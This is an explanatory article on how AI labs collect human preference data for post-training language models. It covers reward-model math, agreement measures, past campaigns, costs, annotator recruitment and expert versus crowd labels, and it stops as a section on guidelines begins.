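# Collecting human preference data for post-training in practice

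## What preference data is and how it trains a model

Preference data is a record of which answers people prefer. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two responses from a language model, and marks the better one. AI companies collect these judgments in bulk and train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on them, because nobody knows how to write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone.

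The person who makes the judgment is an annotator (many papers say "labeler" or "rater"), and each judgment is a comparison. The organization that trains the model is a lab. Labs often buy judgments from a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case, in which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its InstructGPT models through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Labs still work this way. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a document released with the models, describes partnerships with "data work platforms" whose workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

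### Where preference data enters training

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, which was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and facts about the calendar. Given the same prompt, Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, answered in two sentences and stopped.

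Post-training accounts for the difference. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, then moves to training on preferences. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs no preferences because a program can check a mathematical answer or run tests on code.

InstructGPT set the pattern for the first two. Annotators wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for its fine-tuning set. They also ranked responses to another set of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response to predict human preference. OpenAI then used 31,000 prompts without human labels to train the main model to produce responses that score well. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, its base model, 85% of the time.

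Recipes have grown since then. By Lambert's count, Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million example answers and about a million preference pairs. In 2026, several labs train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a specialist called an "alignment teacher", which learned mainly from preferences, some of them newly collected. It handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage of the merger and 30% in the second. Preference training is thus still used, but as one part of a larger process. Models also produce many of the labels, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

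The usual argument for having annotators compare answers rather than write ideal ones is that judging is much easier than writing. Most people cannot write a good poem on demand, but they can say which of two they like better. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* illustrates the general point with sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Sensible people can disagree about which poem is better, however quickly they decide, whereas a completed sudoku is either right or wrong. Judging also has less of an advantage when annotators lack the knowledge to check the content. For example, someone who cannot follow a proof can compare two proofs only superficially.

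Comparisons are also useful because they apply to whole responses and include one that the model should move away from. Fine-tuning on examples instead trains the model to imitate specific text word by word.

### From one comparison to a training signal

*On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture by Lambert, gives the example of two models asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote tidy rhyming couplets about a fish who sees endless wonders in a small bowl. The other wrote looser verse about a fish whose three-second memory makes every lap feel new. Suppose an annotator picks the couplets. The lab stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together as a preference pair. The pair doesn't record why the annotator chose the couplets or whether they are good, only that they beat the alternative. Even when both responses are wrong, the model can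 still learn from the less wrong one.

Next comes the reward model. The lab usually takes a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replaces the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. This model reads a prompt together with a response and returns a score. At first the scores mean nothing. They acquire a meaning through a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which turns the scores of two competitors into a probability that one beats the other. If the first response has score a and the second has score b, then

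P(first wins) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Say the couplets score 1.2 and the looser poem 0.4. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(0.4) is 1.49, and 3.32 divided by their sum of 4.81 gives 0.69. The reward model predicts that the couplets win 69% of the time.

Training compares this prediction with what the annotator did. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome:

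loss = −ln P(chosen response wins)

The annotator chose the couplets, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other poem, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss would have been 1.17. Training then changes the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. For this pair, that means raising the couplets' score and lowering the other poem's.

The size of the update is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the outcome, so a more surprising label changes the model more. In this example, that value is 0.31 if the couplets win and 0.69 if they lose. Once the reward model has learned a pattern well, a correct label that fits the pattern changes little, but a careless label that contradicts it causes a large update in the wrong direction.

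Only the difference between scores counts. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, as Lambert points out, so a reward model's score means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the answers written by their annotators averaged zero. Their annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all these pairs together, treating them as independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass (it memorized the training data at the expense of new cases), because each response appeared in several pairs. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt together in training.

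The formula makes the strong assumption that every response has one score on one scale and that departures from it are noise. A prediction of 69% could mean that all the annotators waver between the two poems, or that 69 in 100 firmly want couplets and 31 firmly do not. In both cases, a model trained with the formula will learn to write couplets. Lambert lists other ways real preferences depart from the assumption: they drift over time, they depend on how someone frames the question, and they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

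Some labs have moved away from Bradley-Terry reward models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text, because recent work had found that such models generalize better. The training data still included human comparisons, such as those in NVIDIA's open HelpSteer3 dataset and user votes from the public comparison site Arena. Training rewarded the model according to how closely its rankings and helpfulness scores matched the recorded ones.

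With a reward model in hand, the lab can turn to the language model itself. The language model generates responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. No annotator reads these responses. The reward model is only a stand-in for people, however, and pushing too hard for a high score can produce text that scores well and that people would dislike. Labs therefore subtract a penalty:

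objective = average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its words have moved from their starting values. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Some methods train on the pairs without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a small Llama model trained with DPO on HelpSteer3 had a tie-adjusted win rate of 59% against the model it started from.

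### The three sources of a dataset

An annotator's choice is the last of several choices that go into a preference pair. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, set this out as a product of probabilities. With x for the prompt, A and B for the two responses and y for the label, the chance that a particular record appears in a dataset is

Pr(x, A, B, y) = Pr(x) × Pr(A, B | x) × Pr(y | A, B, x)

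where the vertical bar means "given". First a prompt comes from somewhere, then one or more models produce responses to it, and then someone labels them.

People shape the first term when they choose whose prompts to use. OpenAI took most of the InstructGPT prompts from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on its website, with a limit of 200 per customer. Over 96% of the data was in English. Comparisons on those prompts could mainly show what English-speaking software customers wanted in 2021.

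The second term depends on which models write the responses and how varied the lab makes those responses. Movva and colleagues give the example of secular and traditional values. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, annotators cannot express a preference between the two outlooks, however strong that preference is. Adding more annotators or better ones would not fix this.

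The label also depends on who the annotators are, the interface they use and the guidelines, which are the written instructions on what counts as better. OpenAI asked annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when it collected training data for InstructGPT, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. An annotator comparing the same two responses to a dangerous request could therefore choose the more obliging one during training data collection and reject it in the final evaluation. Differences in annotators, interfaces and guidelines may help explain why Movva and colleagues found conflicting preferences across seven public datasets.

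The order of the terms also affects how much work a lab has to redo when it makes a change. If it changes its guidelines, it can keep its prompts and responses and pay only for new labels, but if it decides it has the wrong prompts, it has to start over.

### Agreement rate and kappa

Most comparisons have no answer key, so labs often check the labels by giving the same pairs to more than one annotator. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues measured a rate of 72.6% among the annotators who labeled their training data.

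That figure looks better than it is, because two people who flipped coins would agree on about half the pairs. Kappa is a family of measures that correct for this. The version for two annotators, Cohen's kappa, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. If two annotators each choose the first response half the time, they would both choose it by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both choose the second in another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Their observed agreement of 73% is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

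An agreement rate such as 73% is hard to interpret without knowing which options the annotators had and how often they used each one. If both annotators choose the first response about 80% of the time, perhaps out of habit, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and kappa for the same 73% falls to about 0.16. If they instead have three options, including "tie", and use each equally often, chance agreement is only 33% and kappa is about 0.60.

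## How a collection campaign runs and what it costs

Labs collect comparisons in campaigns that last weeks or months. They hire annotators, have them compare responses from the current model, train on the comparisons, and then repeat the process with the improved model. Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described four such campaigns in some detail. These are still among the best public accounts, because most developers have since published much less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) audited the public documents for six families of models and found that most of the useful information came from the first three of these campaigns.

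### Four campaigns compared

OpenAI ran its campaign to train InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues described. Anthropic ran one to train an early assistant, and Bai, Jones and colleagues described that campaign in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Meta ran the other two, for Llama 2 and for the models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

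| Campaign | Comparisons | Rounds | Annotators | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,000 training prompts with 4 to 9 ranked responses each: at least 198,000 pairs, before removing ties | Mostly one stage, with some later additions | About 40 contractors, from Upwork and Scale AI | Mostly models fine-tuned on example answers; some from models already trained on preferences |
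| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | About 162,000 | Three stages; in the last, new models roughly weekly for about five weeks | US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, plus some from Upwork; about 20 people supplied some 80% of the data | The newest models, often several versions at once |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1,418,091 | 14 weekly batches | Number not disclosed | Two variants of the current model |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Total not disclosed | Six | Number not disclosed | Two different models from the latest round |

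The counts are not quite alike because OpenAI's rankings produced many pairs from one reading of the prompt, while Anthropic's annotators held conversations and chose between two responses at every turn. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so Anthropic's 162,000 came from roughly 40,000 conversations.

Meta collected almost nine times as many comparisons for Llama 2 as Anthropic did, partly because it shifted annotation money from writing example answers to comparing answers. It stopped collecting written answers at 27,540. When its researchers checked 180 examples by hand, they found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones, which suggested that annotators' time was better spent on comparisons.

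### Why labels come in batches

The problem with collecting all the comparisons before training is that they cover responses from a model that training will then change.

Suppose a model's poems rarely rhyme. Annotators prefer the few that do, the reward model learns to give rhymes a high score, and reinforcement learning produces a model that always rhymes. Annotators could now judge which of two rhyming poems is better, but the old comparisons contain little information about that, so the reward model's scores for these poems are unreliable. More training against those scores will push the language model toward whatever they happen to favor. To prevent this, the lab has annotators compare the new model's responses, retrains the reward model, and repeats the cycle.

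Anthropic's campaign had three stages. In the first, the lab had only a language model trained to behave as if it had examples of helpful conversations in front of it. Annotators made 44,000 comparisons of its responses for helpfulness. They made another 42,000 in red-teaming, where they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the worse one. Anthropic trained a reward model on these 86,000 comparisons and used it to improve the responses in the second stage. The language model usually generated 16 responses, and annotators saw the ones the reward model scored highest. This stage added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for red-teaming.

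In the third stage, annotators talked to models trained with reinforcement learning. Anthropic replaced these models roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 more comparisons, all for helpfulness. It added each batch to the older data and trained new models on the mixture. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses less varied, Anthropic used several versions at once. Doing so also showed which version annotators liked best, at no extra cost.

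Bai and colleagues tested whether the newer data was better or there was simply more of it. They trained one model on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first stage and another on a dataset of the same size drawn equally from all three stages, with all other settings the same. Annotators clearly preferred the second model. This is good evidence for refreshing the data, but better annotators may explain some of the gain, since the workforce changed during the project and the researchers thought it had probably improved.

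Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth had 249,356, and the last three weeks produced 45% of the total. Meta added annotators throughout, and they became faster with practice. It asked them to write fairly simple prompts at first and harder ones later. The slow start helped because most of the comparisons used responses from the later, better models. Before it had enough of its own data, Meta began training its reward models on public datasets.

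Meta also compared each new Llama 2 model with its predecessor in the next batch, so the comparisons it was buying for training also measured its progress. When Meta trained the third version only on responses from the second, the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta trained later versions on the best responses from all the earlier models, and said this fixed the problem.

For Llama 3, Meta repeated the cycle six times, collecting new comparisons each time. It trained the reward model on everything collected so far, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization (DPO), which most resembled what the model was currently writing. Meta also trained separate versions of the model for code and for languages other than English, and used them to collect better annotations in those areas.

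Refreshing the models makes the annotators' work harder because, as responses improve, the two in a pair become more alike. Anthropic's final reward model predicted annotators' choices 74% of the time on data from the first stage, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. In the Llama 2 campaign, annotators increasingly marked the better response as "negligibly better" or said they were unsure. Labs leave many such labels out of training. Anthropic dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference, and for Llama 3 Meta kept only those where annotators rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". A lab that filters this way may pay for more and more comparisons to get the same number of usable pairs.

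### Buying from a vendor

Lambert describes buying comparisons from a vendor while the field is moving quickly. The first difficulty is finding a vendor with annotators available. Vendors can organize only a limited number of annotators, and they favor customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a new team may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer.

Buyers need to read the contract carefully because the standard terms often forbid them to release the resulting work openly, which is a serious problem for a lab that publishes its models and data. Lambert also describes a recurring pattern of vendors failing to deliver what they had agreed to until customers threatened legal or financial action.

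Next, the lab and the vendor agree on a schedule and on the instructions, long documents covering priorities and awkward cases. A lab must book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. If it then realizes that its next model would be a better source of responses, it cannot simply ask the annotators to wait, because the vendor has planned other work for them.

The vendor then delivers data every week, typically for about six weeks. The lab uses the first weeks for calibration. It reviews the data, tells the vendor what to change and throws away a larger share than it will later. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

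To keep to this timetable, the lab must be able to train on a batch and evaluate the result quickly enough to tell the vendor what is going wrong. Lambert gives the example of an inexperienced team that reaches the last weeks without any clear improvement and has to go on collecting comparisons of responses from models it has little confidence in. Buying written example answers is less rushed because they do not depend on the current model's output.

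Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000, and says much larger ones can differ a great deal. Millions of dollars' worth of data has probably never been used to train a final model. This helps explain why many teams new to preference training use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead.

### What one preference pair costs

A rough estimate shows where the money goes. Suppose that an annotator takes 10 minutes over a comparison and earns $30 an hour. Three annotators judge each pair, the lab keeps 80% of the pairs, and the vendor charges 1.5 times what it pays the annotators. These are round numbers for illustration and do not come from any real contract. The cost is

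cost per kept pair = (hours × hourly pay × annotators per pair × vendor multiple) / share kept

= (1/6 × $30 × 3 × 1.5) / 0.8 = $28.13

One judgment costs $5 in pay, so three judgments per pair cost $15. The vendor's charge brings that to $22.50, and the cost of discarded pairs raises it to about $28 per pair kept. A dataset of 40,000 pairs then costs about $1.1 million. The lab has to collect 50,000 pairs to end up with 40,000, which takes 25,000 hours of work. Finishing in six weeks would require a little over 200 people working 20 hours a week.

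The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Cost per kept pair | Cost of 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $28 | $1.1 million |
| One annotator per pair | $9.40 | $375,000 |
| One annotator, 3 minutes per comparison | $2.80 | $113,000 |
| Only half the pairs kept | $45 | $1.8 million |
| Specialist annotators at $100 an hour | $94 | $3.8 million |

Three minutes is plausible for a quick choice between chat responses. The average response in Llama 3's preference data was 284 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 210 English words, so most people could read two in about two minutes. Ten minutes leaves time to write a prompt, check a few facts and think. Responses to coding prompts were longer, averaging 463 tokens, and may take much more work to check. For very long documents, the Llama 3 team found human annotation largely impractical because the reading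 was tedious and slow, so it relied mainly on synthetic data.

A lab also chooses how many people judge each pair. With a fixed budget, using three annotators per pair instead of one yields a third as many pairs. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that major public preference datasets either had one annotator per item or merged several annotators' labels into one.

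Lambert's figure of $500,000 offers a rough check on these numbers. On the original assumptions, it would pay for about 18,000 kept pairs, or 3,000 for each of the six weeks. With one annotator per pair, it would pay for about 53,000. Both totals are far below Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons, which would have cost about $40 million at $28 each, or about $4 million at $2.80. The lower price is more realistic for short judgments of chat responses, but Meta's actual cost could fall outside this range. Even at three minutes each, the 249,356 comparisons in the last batch would have taken about 12,500 hours, a full working week for more than 300 people.

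None of these estimates includes the cost of the lab's own staff or of the computers that generate the responses. For a small campaign, those could be a large part of the total cost.

### Comparisons and the wider market for human data

Vendors now handle far more money than one such campaign would need. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a startup that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At that rate, contractor pay would total nearly $1.5 billion a year, excluding Mercor's other costs and profit.

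Only part of the daily figure for Mercor can be spending on comparisons, because it covers all of the company's contractors, whatever their task. The Star describes a business in which white-collar professionals teach AI models to do their jobs. Lambert says that, apart from preferences, human data work now consists mainly of writing prompts for post-training and producing very difficult tasks.

Treating all of Mercor's $4 million a day as spending on preference data would be misleading. Under the assumptions behind the $28 estimate, annotators receive $18.75 for each kept pair. At that rate, $4 million a day would pay for about 1.5 million pairs a week, more than Meta collected for Llama 2 in 14 weeks. Even if professionals earned three times as much per hour, it would pay for half a million pairs a week. Mercor's payments are good evidence that AI companies still buy a great deal of human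 work, but they reveal little about how much of it consists of choosing between two responses.

### What developers still disclose

Comparing these campaigns with current ones is difficult because developers have become more secretive. For the audit, Chalkidis asked ten questions about each model family, such as who the annotators were, how many comparisons they made and whether the developer filtered them, and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account). The families were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Only GPT, Claude and Llama had detailed answers for their early models, and the later documents for all three contained much less.

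Meta's documents show the decline in disclosure most plainly. For Llama 2, Meta gave the exact number of comparisons in every weekly batch. For Llama 3, it gave only the percentage of comparisons in each category: 82% general English, 7% coding, 5% multilingual, and 6% reasoning and tool use. The Llama 4 document, from April 2025, has one vague sentence about combining human data from vendors with synthetic data.

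OpenAI published the guidelines for InstructGPT's annotators and described their ages, education and locations. For GPT-4, it said it had collected more comparisons to train its reward models, but not how many or from whom. For GPT-5 and Claude 4, both from 2025, Chalkidis could not find an account of how the companies used human data in training, or a clear statement that they used any.

Anthropic still describes the work in general terms. Its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions much the same "data work platforms" and tasks as its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4. This shows that people still make comparisons for Anthropic, but Chalkidis found no count of them for any Claude model after the first.

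NVIDIA has named some of the preference data behind its Nemotron models and released the HelpSteer datasets, which Lambert calls the largest recent public sets of human preferences for training models. Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons from its 2022 campaign, and it was the only developer in Chalkidis's audit to release data of this kind for the models studied. But according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with all of its human preference data and a full account of how its developer collected it.

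Xu and colleagues write that after 2022 the developers of major models "virtually stopped" reporting annotators' backgrounds and training. They cite Chalkidis for this, so it isn't independent evidence. The date is also slightly too early, because in 2023 Meta still described how it had tested applicants for annotation work on Llama 2, though these tests seem to have been for people who wrote example answers.

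Commercial secrecy is an obvious explanation, since a good dataset is an advantage over competitors. Chalkidis suggests others: developers now write more about reasoning and tools, they may have little new to report about human feedback, and models produce more of the labels. These explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside, because a developer that has replaced most of its annotators with AI feedback could publish the same brief description as one that has hired thousands more.

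## Recruiting and screening annotators

Before collecting comparisons, a lab or its vendor has to decide where to recruit annotators and which applicants to keep. Both decisions affect whose preferences end up in the data.

### Finding candidates

Labs can recruit annotators through crowd platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or Prolific, where large numbers of people do small online tasks. They can also hire individuals by the hour on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork. In 2022, Anthropic found that Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster, but that hourly pay on Upwork made it easier to reward careful work.

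Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names five vendors that find programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists for AI developers: Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had the strongest models but were still hiring specialists, some directly and some through vendors.

A small project needs few annotators and can recruit them directly. For *Eeyore* (2025), a model that plays a person with depression, researchers recruited 10 experienced counselors and senior clinical psychology students. They talked to the model and chose the response that was more like a real patient's, a judgment that requires experience with such patients.

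Applicants usually do some sample work first. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a study of training methods that use human feedback, had crowdworkers compare 24 pairs of responses in a paid qualification round. A test this short is a rough measure. If researchers score it by how often an applicant agrees with them, someone who would agree 75% of the time in the long run would match them on 18 pairs on average, but could easily match them on 14 or 22 by chance. The result of a longer trial is less affected by chance, and the lab can also see whether applicants improve with feedback.

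### OpenAI's test and Anthropic's looser approach

OpenAI screened applicants for InstructGPT on four criteria.

The first criterion was agreement about sensitive speech, meaning anything likely to cause strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political text. OpenAI's researchers labeled prompts and responses for sensitivity, then measured how often applicants gave the same labels. For the second criterion, applicants ranked several responses to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.

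The third was a writing test. Applicants answered a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7. Finally, OpenAI asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. It wanted a team that could recognize offensive content in many areas, but for legal reasons it could not hire contractors by demographic group.

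The researchers used soft cutoffs of about 75% agreement on sensitive speech and on rankings, and 6 out of 7 for writing. They made the final choice of annotators subjectively.

A test like this favors people who judge as the researchers do. If the researchers liked thorough answers, an applicant who liked short ones would have lost marks for a difference in taste. The cutoff was also demanding. Researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so OpenAI was asking applicants to agree with its researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

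It is less clear how much the test mattered. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and used none of their labels for training. These annotators agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group, and they too strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have produced a more uniform group, or a model that only the screened annotators liked. However, three of the four screening criteria concerned sensitive content, which appeared in only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model, so an effect on those prompts could easily be too small to see in the averages.

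Anthropic's approach in 2022 was much looser. It invited US-based Mechanical Turk workers with Amazon's "master" qualification, after spot checks suggested that work from the general and international pools was considerably worse. It then looked closely only at the 20 or so most prolific workers. The researchers judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and did not select for agreement with the researchers. They thought people who write well and ask interesting questions would also be better judges of answers. They kept a list of workers they wanted to continue with and banned a few whose work was very poor.

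Anthropic later found that its researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of comparisons, well below OpenAI's 75% cutoff. Yet Anthropic's largest reward model, which was trained on comparisons from similar annotators, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. This is probably because individual mistakes partly cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons.

This argument for light screening holds only if annotators make different mistakes. When most make the same mistake, the reward model learns it. For example, Anthropic's annotators often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, and more labels from the same people would not have corrected that.

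### The move to specialists

Shared mistakes are more likely when annotators cannot follow the content, and this is the main reason to hire specialists for technical prompts. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets show the change. For HelpSteer2 (2024), according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, Scale AI recruited roughly 1,000 crowdworkers, who had to be fluent in English and live in the United States. For HelpSteer3 (2025), NVIDIA used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and set separate entry requirements for three of the four parts of the dataset:

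| Part of HelpSteer3 | Vendor | Extra entry requirement | Samples | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | None | 18,638 | 0.896 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | Scale AI | Degree in a relevant subject | 4,918 | 0.894 |
| Code | Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering | 8,857 | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | Translated | Fluency in the language | 8,063 | 0.857 |

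Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. By this measure, specialists in science and code agreed with one another about as much as the general annotators did. However, NVIDIA calculated the values after removing outlying labels, so they cannot show whether a degree makes someone a better judge.

Three to five people judged each HelpSteer3 sample, and each annotator made only about 20 to 30 judgments on average. Anthropic's 20 most active annotators made around 6,500 each. One person's quirks therefore affect HelpSteer3 much less, although a vendor's habits may still affect it. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one response "better", whereas Translated's more often chose "slightly better" or disagreed about which response was better. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained people to give stronger judgments, but the multilingual prompts may also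 have been easier.

Researchers who build benchmarks, which are used to test models rather than train them, sometimes recruit even more selectively. *JudgmentBench* (2026) recruited 51 lawyers, 11 of them from two large US law firms. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) used Surge AI to find experts in mathematics and 30 other subjects at $250 an hour, but still found it hard to get them to agree on which responses were correct or better.

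### Testing the work itself

A degree is easy to check, but it does not prove that someone can compare answers well. A consortium of Polish research institutes tested this directly when it built PLLuM, a family of Polish language models. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025), in *PLLuM*, describe how it chose its outside annotators from 70 applications. (About 40% of all the annotators were the project's own researchers and trained specialists.)

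Applicants rated responses from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, safety, fairness and language quality. They corrected mistakes in grammar, spelling and style, wrote better answers where the model's were inadequate, and briefly explained their low ratings and corrections. The consortium chose people whose ratings matched reference ratings, who gave clear reasons and who knew the subject matter. When a rating differs from the reference, the written explanation can show whether the applicant missed an error or had different priorities.

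The successful applicants and the project's own annotators then did a pilot on 100 gold items, which experts had already labeled. They received individual reports and discussed difficult cases in groups. Only those who agreed with the experts often enough could start the real work. Outside annotators handled only neutral prompts, while trained staff at one institute, NASK, handled the toxic and controversial ones.

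Marking tests like these takes a lot of staff time. A vendor that recruits thousands of people could save some of that time by having an AI model interview applicants. An interview can help establish whether someone knows tax law, but it reveals much less about whether they will still read both responses carefully after three hours, so it cannot replace trial work.

### Whether experts give better labels

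The best public data on this question comes from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports 227 annotators in total. According to Zhang and colleagues, the project recruited annotators through Prolific and determined their expertise from their education, such as whether they had a graduate degree. The experts and crowdworkers therefore differed less than the labels suggest.

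*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared expert and crowdworker labels. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items, so Jha focused on the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these items. In most of these cases one group chose a tie, but on 9.2% of the items the groups chose opposite winners.

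These figures seem to show that expertise changes the labels, but identical groups would also produce some reversals. Suppose that everyone, expert or not, has an 80% chance of choosing the first response and a 20% chance of choosing the second. Two people both choose the first 64% of the time and both choose the second 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. The share of opposite verdicts, among items where both pairs agree internally, is

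(2 × 0.64 × 0.04) / 0.68² = 11%

This is slightly more than the 9.2% in MultiPref, and it arises without any difference between the groups. Real items vary in difficulty, so the calculation does not prove that the groups were alike, but it makes a reversal rate of 9.2% weak evidence that they differed. Jha found a similar rate, 8.5%, in the MT-Bench dataset, where the two groups were the benchmark's creators and recruited experts.

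Other results from MultiPref suggest a small but real difference between expert and crowd labels. Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the win rates of the six models in the dataset by at most 2.8 points and did not change their ranking. Jha estimates, though, that a ranking of ten models would probably have changed.

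How the labels would affect a trained model is still unknown. Jha did not train reward models on the two sets and only conjectures that they would differ. *RE-PO* (2025) provides the closest evidence. Its method estimates each annotator's reliability from the data and gives unreliable annotators less weight. On MultiPref, models trained this way did better than models trained with ordinary DPO. By the method's estimates, most annotators were reliable, but a sizable minority were less so. This supports judging annotators by their work, but does not show whether the unreliable ones were mostly crowdworkers.

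Expertise may make more difference in some fields than in others. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared ratings of 200 conversations and found a median kappa of only 0.20 between crowdworkers and experts, against 0.60 between AI models and experts. Neither training the crowdworkers nor averaging their ratings closed the gap, although the crowdworkers may also have made less effort. Experts do not always agree with each other either. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, two experts reached a kappa of 0.80 on a quality called "Soothe" but only 0.40 on "Endorse".

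Studies like these measure crowdworkers against experts, so crowdworkers score badly whenever they disagree with the experts. That standard makes sense for judging whether a proof is valid or a drug dose is safe, but less sense for judging tone or length, where a lab may care more about what ordinary users like. Paying for expertise is therefore most justified where a response can be wrong in ways that a layperson would miss.

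### What is known about the people

OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT annotators is unusually detailed, but only 19 of about 40 people answered it. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and 89% had at least an undergraduate degree, though none had a doctorate. With so few respondents, each person accounts for about 5 percentage points. The survey was voluntary, so the annotators who did not reply may differ from those who did.

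Some smaller projects describe all their annotators. The 17 annotators for *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian preference dataset, were 11 students and 6 professionals aged 20 to 55, and 9 of the 17 studied or worked in information technology. Most of the information about the commercial workforce comes from journalists. Bianet describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people doing the work on top of a full-time job.

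Even a complete survey of annotators' backgrounds can mislead if it ignores how many labels each person contributed. A few people supplied most of Anthropic's comparisons in 2022, so the ages or nationalities of the whole group would be a poor guide to whose preferences the model learned. Xu and colleagues recommend recording annotators' backgrounds so that researchers can later reweight the data to match a target population. Researchers would also need to know who made each judgment to do this.

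## Writing the guidelines annotators follow

Even careful annotators may be unsure whether to prefer a useful response with a small mistake or a dull one with no mistakes. Labs answer such questions in their guidelines, and two labs can give opposite answers.

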